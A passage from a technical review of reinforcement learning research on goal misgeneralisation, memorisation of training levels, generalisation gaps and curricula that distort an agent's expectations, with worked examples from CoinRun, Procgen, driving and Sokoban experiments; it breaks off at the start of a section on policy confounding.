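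An agent could act optimally for the rewarded goal, U, under all the training conditions and for a different goal, V, everywhere else. Its training score would be perfect, so the score could not distinguish it from an agent that pursues U throughout. Training for longer or making the reward more accurate would not distinguish them either, unless the designer added conditions under which U and V require different behaviour.

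The lemma establishes that the method may produce such an agent, but not how likely this is. It also applies only when the goals agree exactly. If the cheese is away from the corner in 2 mazes out of 100, corner-seeking is no longer optimal and the lemma does not apply. But training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately maximising average return can still produce the wrong goal if levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough.

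Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the best policy on any possible level. Koch and colleagues compare harmful ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Two reward functions can both fit everything an agent has done so far but make different actions optimal in a situation nobody has observed.

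### What decides between them?

Koch and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the true goal, when the agent achieves it more often, or when the true reward is hard to predict without it. For example, running right is a simple rule for choosing actions, and an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and the experiments did not vary simplicity or frequency separately.

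The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues geometrically that training favours simpler goals. In a network with only three parameters, a goal that fixed one of them would leave a surface of settings that work, while a goal that fixed two would leave only a line. Training should therefore be more likely to find the simpler goal, which fixes fewer parameters. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. The tree-chopping agent fits both ideas, since indiscriminate chopping was the simpler behaviour and also the first to earn reward.

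"Simple" also has to mean simple for the network, which may differ from what a person would call simple. The apparent preference for colour over shape is an example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original comparison was flawed because shrinking the game image to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

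The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is red plus green. The agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. On a black background, a green line looks identical to the yellow training line in the green grid, and a red line does not appear there. An agent that relies on the green grid will choose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour, and a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

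Training settles on one grid or the other more or less arbitrarily. With black backgrounds, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred red lines and green lines, although many had no strong preference. The strength of agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so other factors also mattered. Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single trained agent would not have revealed how much agents' preferences depended on the random seed.

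Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result on colour and shape. They trained agents to reach objects with one of four shapes and one of three colours, then placed them in mazes with two objects. Agents generally pursued objects that shared the training object's shape more than those that shared its colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The study trained only one agent for each of the 12 training objects, so it is less able to rule out chance than the 100-seed experiment. Still, both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so such networks do not have a fixed preference for colour. How easily an agent can pick out a feature seems to depend on the particular objects and on how the image encodes them. When agents then trained on a second object, the first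 object's features kept some influence.

The CoinRun failure also occurs with more than one network design. The original agents had no memory of earlier frames. Shah and colleagues used a network with memory and a different training algorithm, and their agents ran to the end of the level too.

Even two parts of one network can learn different proxies. The original agents' network had one output for actions and another for the value function, and both used the same image-processing layers. In the 2022 version of the study, Koch and colleagues found that predicted return was much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function's predictions tracked reaching the wall and were highest just before it. But the actions simply moved the agent right, taking it straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

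### Is it a goal or a reflex?

An agent that walks through the end of the level seems to have learned to press right rather than to pursue a goal. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports figures that support this objection. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, while a policy that ignored the screen and chose randomly among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent. Shah and colleagues likewise found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward. Both results are good evidence that the agents were not seeking the coin, but they don't show that the agents had some other goal.

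Part of the answer is that saying an agent has a goal is a claim about its behaviour. Koch and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if describing it as having that goal helps to predict what it will do. This definition alone would be too permissive, because any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. They therefore exclude such goals, just as Shah and colleagues ask for a non-trivial task. The description then has to predict competent behaviour on levels the agent has never seen.

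By this standard, the maze is stronger evidence than CoinRun. The route to the upper right corner is different in every new maze, so an agent can't reliably get there by moving in a fixed direction or repeating a memorised string of turns. If we assume the agent goes to the corner, we can predict both where it will end up and that it will leave the cheese behind.

The 2022 version turns this idea into a calculation that compares two explanations of a path. Either an agent was heading for some goal, with occasional random moves, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that mapped its observations to its actions. Koch and colleagues tried this on paths through a 20 by 20 grid. When the goal had moved and the path led to its old position, the probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999, the same as for a path to the correct goal. For a path that wandered at random until it met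 a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

The researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the calculation shows that the definition can separate clear cases, but not that the CoinRun agent has a goal. The device was also a weak alternative, since it could observe only the type of square in front of it. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that it is difficult to choose which goals to consider.

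Brown and Young tested 108 trained agents on all 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had encountered in training. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent. A reflexive attraction to certain features could produce the same scores, but those scores would predict the agent's choices just as well.

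New tests can change which goal best describes an agent's behaviour. After the first CoinRun results, Jacob Hilton, who had studied the game's agents, commented on the post by jbkjr and Langosco that the agent was undoubtedly "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". The later test with the permeable wall showed that "move right" was a better description. In keys and chests, adamShimi suggested that the agent might be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, which is a different goal from collecting as many keys as possible. Some of the agents that seemed to prefer yellow are better described as going to whatever shows up in the green grid, which correctly predicts that they choose a green line over a yellow gem.

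## When does an agent memorise levels instead of learning the task?

An agent that has memorised its training levels repeats what worked in each one, without having learned any general goal, right or wrong. The standard check is to test it on held-out levels, which come from the same generator but play no part in training. The generalisation gap compares the two:

gap = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels

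### How many levels does it take?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun to measure this gap. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved with the better of the two networks they tested at every training-set size.

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved when new | Gap (points) |
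|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Agents needed far more training levels to generalise in mazes. When they could see only a nine-by-nine patch around themselves, agents trained on 8,000 mazes solved 98 per cent of those mazes but 83 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues later found the same pattern across Procgen's 16 games, where closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised scores on the training levels as well as on new ones. They attributed this to the mixture of levels acting as a curriculum, with skills learned on some levels helping on others.

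A small gap alone does not show that an agent is skilled. The weaker CoinRun network had a gap of 1.7 points after training on 16,000 levels, about the same as the better network's after 4,000, but it solved only 88 per cent of new levels. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because agents did badly on both training and new levels.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) recommends comparing an agent's scores on training levels and new levels with those of an agent that acts at random. In the game Heist, trained agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while a random agent averaged 3.15. Longer training raised the score on training levels to 6.94, well above the random agent's 3.54, but did not improve the score on new levels.

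Test scores also depend on how the tester picks actions. A policy usually gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when actions were drawn at random and 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken, which is below the random agent's 1.17. In some other games, always taking the most probable action did better. Keshari used short training runs, which leave policies with probability spread more evenly across actions, so the choice may matter less for fully trained agents. Still, nine of the eleven research codebases that tested on held-out levels drew actions at random without an explicit choice to do so.

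### Why recognising a level pays

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on a finite set of levels, a policy that identifies the level can get more reward than the best general policy. For example, a player who has memorised a CoinRun level can take a running jump without looking because they know the landing is safe, but has to slow down in a new level. The paper compares memorising agents to speed-runners, who learn a game by heart to finish it as fast as possible.

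Their experiment fits this account. An agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 in training and 7.47 on new levels, whereas an agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 and 9.05. The more general agent also took about five frames longer on average to reach the coin on the training levels, although this varied widely. Maximising reward on a small set of levels therefore pushes an agent away from the policy the designer wants.

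An agent can identify a training level by its artwork or by its events, for example if only one level has two enemies before the first platform. Randomising the artwork removes only the visual clue. The events are harder to deal with, because an agent that can't see everything at once has to remember what has happened to play at all.

Bertran and colleagues tried to discourage tricks that work only in particular levels. They split the training levels into groups, trained a policy for each group, and had the agent act on the average of those policies. A blind jump that is safe only in one group's levels then has a low probability in the average, because the other groups' policies rarely choose it. The method raised the score on new levels from 7.47 to 8.23.

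### The timer in the corner

An agent can also memorise levels by relying on details on the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving right. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. Each level plays out the same way every time, so the timer indicates how far the agent should have got, and the background scrolls as the agent advances.

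Two further tests support the maps. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Runs typically differed by about 40, so the improvement is probably real, but its modest size suggests that the timer was only one of several misleading cues.

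An agent can memorise levels by fitting features of its observations that have no bearing on how the environment works, which Song and colleagues call observational overfitting. In their model, one part of each observation relates to the situation in the same way in every level, and another part relates to it differently in each level. Suppose the agent sees two numbers, and in the training level both equal the distance it should move. Following the first number, the second or their average works equally well, so training on that level gives the agent no reason to prefer the first. If the second number changes sign in a new level, an agent that follows it moves the wrong way, and one that averages the two stays still.

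In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) randomly swapped neighbouring features inside the network during training to weaken false links between rewards and irrelevant visual features. Their agents generalised better on Procgen.

### Reading the level from the network

An agent that treats each level differently has to represent which level it is in, so memorisation should be detectable in its network. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) tested this in agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. In these agents, the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which computes the value function, share most of their layers. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the output of the last shared layer during play. After ordinary training, with every level equally likely, the classifier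 was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

They also tried two adaptive rules for choosing levels. One, the original rule of prioritised level replay, favours levels where the value function makes large errors (its value loss). The other favours levels that the classifier finds hard to identify. In the table, a score of 100 is the average test score under uniform sampling.

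| Sampling rule | Classifier accuracy | Level information (nats) | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 3.31 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| High value loss | 35% | 2.61 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Hard to identify | 19% | 2.00 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

Level information is an estimate of the mutual information, I, between the network's representation and the identity of the level. Mutual information measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about which level the agent is in. With 200 equally likely levels, that uncertainty starts at ln 200, or about 5.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Mutual information is therefore 0 if the representation contains no information about the level and 5.3 nats if it always identifies the level. The estimates come from a linear classifier, which can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so they are likely to be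 too low.

Across games and sampling rules, level information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. Measuring it requires no held-out levels, which is useful to a designer with few to spare. However, it accounts for only about 36 per cent of the variation in the gap, so it can serve as a warning sign but cannot replace testing on new levels.

A high reading can also occur when the agent hasn't memorised levels. In Procgen's Maze game, the agent sees the whole layout and needs it to find the way, and the classifier identified between 65 and 70 per cent of levels under all three rules. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfect agent may have to carry some level information. Its example is an agent that accepts good parts on an assembly line and rejects faulty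 ones. If 10 per cent of parts are faulty in one level and 50 per cent in another, a rejection is evidence that the agent is in the second level. If the two levels are equally likely, perfect decisions carry about 0.10 nats of information about the level, out of a possible 0.69.

Identifying the level helps the critic more than the actor, because future return depends on what the rest of the level contains. In experiments with separate representations for the actor and critic, the actor's contained 20 per cent less level information than a shared representation, and the critic's contained 35 per cent more. A classifier that reads a shared layer therefore picks up some information that helps predict return but may never affect the agent's actions.

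This also suggests why choosing levels by value loss reduces memorisation. Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but the agent will earn 10 in one and 4 in the other. A critic that can't tell them apart does best to predict 7, and is wrong by 3 each time. It can bring the error to zero only by identifying the level. Low error is thus a sign of memorisation, and selecting by value loss means the agent plays such levels less. The evidence supports this mechanism only weakly. Level information and value loss had a correlation of only −0.18, and in three of the 16 games the classifier was more accurate under this rule than under uniform sampling.

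### A limit on the gap

Bertran and colleagues derived an upper limit on the gap from the amount of information a policy carries about its training levels. Garcin and colleagues write it as

gap ≤ √((2D²/|L|) × I)

where |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range that returns can span. Take D as 10 and suppose the representation always gives the level away, so I is 5.3. With 200 levels, 2D²/|L| is 1 and the limit is √5.3, or about 2.3. With 2,000 levels and the same I, it falls to √0.53, or about 0.73. The information might also grow with the number of levels, to at most ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, which would make the limit 0.87.

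Measured gaps can be larger than this. In Heist, where an episode earns either 0 or 10, the gap under uniform sampling was about 5.1. The original proof concerns the average gap over many possible training sets, and its I is the information the trained policy carries about the whole set. The classifier instead measures how well the agent's representation identifies the current level within one set, a quantity that cannot exceed 5.3 nats for 200 levels. The formula gives a reason to expect that more levels and less level information will both narrow the gap, but the case for using the classifier rests on the measured correlation.

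The formula also doesn't guarantee a minimum for either the training or the test score. A policy that ignores the screen carries no information about the level and has no gap between the two scores, but it is useless. Favouring levels that were hard to identify produced the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest test score, because the agent learned less in training. In the game Leaper, agents trained this way scored 2.8 on training levels and 2.7 on new ones. Agents trained on levels with high value loss had the same gap but played far better, scoring 7.2 and 7.1.

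### More levels, but the wrong ones

Generating more levels can reduce memorisation caused by having too few, but Garcin and colleagues found that the curriculum can then train agents on a mix of levels unlike the original. In Miner, agents trained with uniform sampling did better on new levels as the training set grew, which narrowed the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Under value-loss sampling the gap also narrowed, but only because scores on the training levels fell. Those agents still did well on the mix of levels that the curriculum chose for them.

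The generalisation gap can't measure this, but the shift gap can. The shift gap is the agent's average return on the curriculum's mix of levels minus its average return on the original training levels when each is equally likely. An agent that averages 0.9 on the curriculum's mix and 0.3 on the original levels has a shift gap of 0.6.

They then built a grid world to test the trade-off. The agent sees only a small area around it and must find a goal. Moss is more common near the goal, and lava, which ends the episode, is more common far from it, so a good agent heads for moss. The designer has 512 such levels. Domain randomisation, robust level replay and ACCEL instead generated their own levels by placing or editing tiles at random.

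DRED (data-regularised environment design) first trains a generative model on the 512 levels. The model compresses each level into a list of numbers and learns to rebuild the level from them. To make a new level, DRED blends the numbers for two levels and has the model build a level from the result. It considers the new level only if the agent solves it at least once. The agent starts on the original levels, and DRED gradually adds generated ones. The first three columns below give the percentage of levels solved. The edge cases had much less moss than the training levels, and half of them also had much more lava.

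| Method | Original levels | Held-out levels | Edge cases | Gap in return | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 99 | 77 | 40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prioritised level replay | 100 | 79 | 45 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Domain randomisation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Robust level replay | 28 | 29 | 19 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| DRED | 100 | 95 | 87 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

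Agents that trained only on the 512 levels partly memorised them. The three methods that generated levels at random had almost no gap, but their agents solved fewer than half of the held-out levels. An agent that had learned nothing would also have no gap. ACCEL's large shift gap rules this out for its agents, because they did well on the levels they trained on. They had learned to handle randomly placed tiles, where moss doesn't indicate where the goal is. The shift gaps for domain randomisation and robust level replay varied too much between runs to support the same conclusion.

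The comparison gives DRED an advantage, since the researchers designed the task to expose this kind of drift and gave the 512 levels to DRED but not to the UED methods it was compared with. Two variants help to separate the causes. ACCEL solved 57 per cent of held-out levels when it started from the 512 levels and edited them freely. A version of DRED that used the same random edits, but introduced the edited levels gradually, solved 89 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the original levels prominent early in training, and the generative model added the last few percentage points. Moss and lava are visible, but a curriculum can also shift hidden random conditions and so distort what an agent expects.

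### A shortcut in every level

Testing on held-out levels can't show whether an agent relies on a regularity that holds in every level, such as the coin's place at the far right in standard CoinRun. The gap of 0.3 points after training on 16,000 levels therefore does not show whether those agents were seeking the coin or just running right.

The level classifier would not detect this fault either. An agent that always presses right acts the same way in every level, so its actions carry no information about which level it is in. Training an agent to ignore the details of particular levels could even make it more likely to learn such a rule.

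DRED would probably preserve the shortcut too, because its generative model learns to imitate the training levels and would keep putting the coin at the far right. In the moss world, the designer wants this imitation because moss also helps the agent find the goal in the levels where it will be used. If moss in deployment grew far from the goal instead, an agent that follows moss would move away from the goal, and no one could have detected this problem from the 512 training levels or the 2,048 held-out ones.

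## How can a curriculum distort what an agent expects?

Black ice is hard to spot, so a curriculum that looks for instructive levels might put it on half of a driving agent's training roads, even though only one road in ten will be icy when the agent is in use. The agent could learn to handle ice well but drive too slowly on dry roads because it expects ice everywhere. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift, meaning that conditions occur more or less often in the curriculum than in deployment. Such an agent may have the right goal and skills that work on new levels, but it is wrong about how often conditions occur. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) calls avoiding this "an important alignment problem", since designers want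 an inventive curriculum but also want sensible behaviour in a setting they know about in advance.

### When do the frequencies matter?

A shift in frequencies does no harm if the agent can tell which condition it is in. Jiang and colleagues show this with the value function. Let θ be the condition, such as icy or dry, and let τ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. The expected future return of a policy π is then

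V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ)

where the sum runs over all the conditions. Each condition's return counts in proportion to how probable that condition is, given what the agent has seen. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

Here P(θ) is how often the condition occurs, and P(τ | θ) is how likely the agent's observations are under that condition. A curriculum that changes only the mix of conditions changes P(θ) but not P(τ | θ).

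Suppose the car has a perfectly reliable ice warning light. When the light is on, P(τ | θ) is zero for a dry road, so the probability of ice is 1 however common ice is in training, and the best action is the same under any mix of icy and dry roads. Without the light, the observations may fit both conditions. The training frequencies then stay in the sum and can change which action is best.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of icy roads and 20 per cent of dry roads look wet. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 on a dry road and −10 on ice, while driving slowly earns 2 on either.

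| | Deployment | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Icy roads | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of ice when the road looks wet | 31% | 80% |
| Expected reward for driving fast | 3.8 | −6 |
| Expected reward for driving slowly | 2 | 2 |

On a wet-looking road, the agent should drive fast in deployment, but the curriculum teaches it to slow down.

Jiang and colleagues call hidden conditions of this kind aleatoric, meaning that further training would not remove the uncertainty. This may be because the environment is random or because finding out would take too much effort. A hidden condition can also suddenly become obvious, as when a car starts to skid.

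The argument holds only if every condition the agent could meet in deployment still occurs sometimes in training. If the curriculum drops a condition, the agent gets no practice in it, so a warning light won't help. The argument also applies to the best policy for a given mix of conditions, which training may not find. A network trained with ice on only a few roads in a million may handle it badly even when the ice is visible.

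The two identical-looking T-mazes that stall regret-based training are an extreme case. The teacher shows both mazes equally often, so the agent learns to guess. If the goal is in the left arm in 90 per cent of deployment mazes, always turning left would earn 0.8 on average, while guessing earns 0. A minimax regret policy can therefore do badly in deployment.

### Apple or banana?

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Getting through the rooms takes practice, because the agent has to kick open locked doors and loses health if it kicks a wall. Only one fruit earns a reward, and nothing on the screen indicates which.

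The apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels and gives a reward of 3 when correct. The banana is correct in the other 30 per cent and gives a reward of 10. An agent that always eats the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and one that always eats the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If q is the probability that the apple is correct, the apple becomes the better choice when 3q > 10(1 − q), or q > 10/13 (about 77 per cent), so an increase of seven percentage points is enough to reverse the decision.

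Maximising regret can lead a teacher to cause that shift. While the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher chooses apple levels. Once these are common enough, the agent switches to the apple. Its regret is then 10 on banana levels, so the teacher switches to those. The cycle could settle if the agent learned to choose at random, eating the apple 3 times in 13, which minimises its largest regret. But the average reward of that policy on the real mix is only about 2.8.

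In the experiment, robust prioritised level replay did produce large swings in the share of apple levels and had the worst returns of the methods tested. Domain randomisation used the correct odds but did not help the agent with the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. After 200 million training steps, neither method had taught the agent to eat the banana consistently.

The most successful method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, kept the replay curriculum for the rooms but always drew the correct fruit using the real odds. These agents solved levels with more rooms than the other agents did, and learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the end. The researchers also set q to 0.5 and 0.3. As the theory predicts, the ordinary curriculum did less harm as q moved away from 10/13, because it then took a larger shift to change the best choice.

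### Practising on ice without expecting it

Naive grounding works well in the fruit example because the hidden condition affects only the final reward. Ice, however, affects the whole drive, and if the designer always draws it at its real frequency, the agent gets little practice on very icy tracks. Jiang and colleagues designed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritised Level Replay) so that the curriculum can include icy tracks without teaching the agent that ice is common.

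SAMPLR runs two simulators. The first contains the track that the curriculum chose. At each step, the second copies the car's physical state and resamples the ice on the track ahead, using the probability of ice in deployment given the track so far. The agent then acts in the second simulator and trains on the resulting reward and next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition. The curriculum still determines which situations the agent gets into, but the consequences of the agent's actions follow the deployment probabilities.

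In their experiment, each section of track had its own chance of being icy, and that chance varied from track to track, with an average of 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. After a car has crossed some icy sections and some dry ones, the probability of ice on the next section is

(1 + icy sections) / (16 + icy sections + dry sections)

After 20 dry sections, this is 1/36, or about 3 per cent. After 8 icy sections and 12 dry ones, it is 9/36, or 25 per cent. An agent on an unusually icy track therefore trains with a lot of ice ahead, but only after it has seen evidence of this on the track.

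Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps on randomly shaped tracks and then tested them on longer copies of Formula 1 tracks. The ice was invisible, and the car could neither accelerate nor brake on it. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
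| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The 75-point difference between robust replay and naive grounding on the deployment mix is the best evidence that the shift did harm, because the two methods replayed tracks the same way and differed only in how they drew the ice. The difference between robust replay and domain randomisation is less certain, since both averages have standard errors above 20. SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the deployment mix and did much better at 40 per cent ice, so the extra practice helped without making the agent too cautious. No method produced an agent that drove well at 60 per cent ice or above.

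Robust replay showed its agents less ice than domain randomisation did, the opposite of the shift in the usual example of an over-cautious driver. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm selected dry tracks more often because they offer higher returns, which leaves more room for regret. A designer who assumed that a curriculum always favours hard conditions would have corrected for too much ice instead of too little.

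SAMPLR needs a simulator that can start from any state, a way to calculate how likely each hidden condition is from what has happened so far, and the real frequencies of those conditions. The driving experiment had exact versions of all three, so it tested the method under ideal conditions. Training took about 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods. If the designer's estimate of the real frequencies is biased, the agent will inherit that bias. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a system that relies on a skewed estimate of its users' demographics.

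Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) later applied the same principle to the tasks themselves. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, they matched a robot's simulated navigation tasks to the distribution of real ones. They report a success rate 6.8 per cent higher than with a leading curriculum method and 6.5 per cent higher than with a curriculum designed by experts. Their method also tracks the robot's past tasks and performance, so the matching may account for only part of the gain.

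### When an easier task hides a clue

Correcting how often a hidden condition occurs does not help if the curriculum removes the clue that reveals it. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) shows this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. At every step, a hidden variable takes one of two values, and the box looks yellow for one and blue for the other. Pushing the box into the goal earns 10 under the yellow value and loses 10 under the blue value. The yellow value comes up a quarter of the time, so the agent should wait until the box is yellow and then push.

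A designer might try to make the task easier by always making the box yellow. This does not change the rewards, because they depend on the hidden variable and the colour only reflects it. Pushing a yellow box now earns 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, so the agent learns never to push. In terms of Bayes' rule, the edit keeps P(θ) the same but changes P(τ | θ), because a yellow box used to be possible under only one value of the hidden variable and now appears under both.

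The hidden variable is a confounder, meaning it influences both something the agent sees and the reward. Li and colleagues' test for safe edits starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. For each feature the curriculum might edit, the designer adds a switch to the diagram to record whether that feature has been edited. The edit is safe for a given action if, once we know what the agent sees and does, knowing the switch's setting would not help us predict the rewards that the action can affect.

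Moving the box closer to the goal passes this test because the agent can see where the box is, however it got there. Fixing the box's colour fails, because pushing a yellow box that is next to the goal will certainly earn a reward if nobody has fixed its colour, but probably won't if somebody has. Li and colleagues prove that when an edit passes, the best action is the same in the easier task and the original, in any situation that the best policies for both tasks can reach.

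Even when tasks are safe, training on one decision may overwrite what the agent learned about another. Li and colleagues therefore build the curriculum backwards from the last decision. In Sokoban, the box starts next to the goal in the first tasks and further away in later ones, so the agent keeps practising the final push.

The researchers tried four curriculum algorithms, including prioritised level replay, on coloured Sokoban and two mazes in which the agent should push a button before stepping on the goal. Without the test, 66 to 69 per cent of the tasks that the algorithms chose were misleading in Sokoban, and 87 to 90 per cent in the simpler button maze. Agents trained this way did not learn the best policy in any of the three environments. When the researchers excluded the misleading edits, agents learned it with all four algorithms and did better than agents trained only on the full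 task. Ordinary ways of scoring tasks did not steer the curriculum away from misleading ones, though the percentages do not indicate how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers deliberately let the algorithms change the colours.

A later version, *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025), notes that the same failure can happen without a confounder if the agent can't see everything that affects the reward. If it can, all edits to the state are safe by the paper's test. The paper also acknowledges that the method may not work if the diagram is wrong or hard to obtain.

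Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without the diagram. They train several copies of a model to predict what happens in a task, and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign that the task's causal structure is unfamiliar. On a task of steering through a narrow gate, their agents had an average return of 6.17, compared with 5.6 for the strongest alternative. This does not solve the Sokoban problem, because the method assumes no randomness and no hidden variables. It also favours unfamiliar tasks, which may include misleading ones. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with hidden confounders by looking for a policy that is safe in the worst environment consistent with the data. Their method does not choose a curriculum. They tested it on 12 Atari games.

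### Comparing training with deployment

A designer can look for these distortions by logging how often each condition occurs in training, if the condition affects which action is best and the agent cannot observe it when it acts. The designer then compares these frequencies with those expected in deployment and works out whether the difference could change the best action. In the fruit game, raising the share of apple levels from 70 to 75 per cent would not change the best action, but raising it to 80 per cent would.

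The log should show how the share of apple levels changes during training, because a share that swings between 40 and 100 per cent can still average 70 per cent overall. It should also count steps, not just levels. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that an agent's experience changes both because the curriculum picks different levels and because the agent's own policy takes it to different places within them. If a car tends to crash as soon as it reaches ice, the agent will spend very little time driving on ice even if half the tracks are icy.

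A designer who counted each condition separately would miss the problem in coloured Sokoban, because the hidden variable keeps its usual frequency. The designer would need to record how often an action earns a reward when the agent sees a particular clue. Pushing a yellow box into the goal earns a reward every time in the original game, but a quarter of the time when the curriculum fixes the colour.

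Testers should also evaluate the finished agent at deployment frequencies and score the rare conditions separately. SAMPLR and naive grounding looked equally good on the deployment mix, and only the icier tracks showed a difference between them. If testers include extra icy roads, they must reweight the results to match deployment. An agent that succeeds on 95 per cent of dry roads and 40 per cent of icy ones would average 67.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. If a tenth of real roads are icy, its expected success rate in deployment is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 per cent.

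*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how neural networks work internally, uses the same correction when testers focus on cases similar to failures they have already found. It weights each result by the case's frequency in the real distribution divided by its frequency in the test. A few results with very large weights could dominate the average, so the method always draws a fixed share of cases from the real distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2.

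If the score at deployment frequencies is poor, a second training run can help find the cause. The designer keeps the same curriculum but draws the suspect condition at its real frequency, as in naive grounding. If the score recovers, the shift probably caused the poor score. When nobody knows the real frequency, the designer can calculate the frequency at which the best action changes and test on both sides of it. In the fruit game, an agent that always eats the banana makes the best choice whether the apple is correct in 30 per cent of levels or 70 per cent, so a rough estimate would be enough.

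## How do habits and training order leave false lessons?

An agent can distort its own training data even if the curriculum gets every frequency right. Once it settles on one way of doing a task, it keeps arriving in the same places under the same circumstances, and unrelated things start to occur together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, a false correlation between observations and rewards that the agent's own repeated behaviour creates. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee and makes photocopies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine, so it enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked and the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, it comes back with a photocopy.

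### Forgetting the signal

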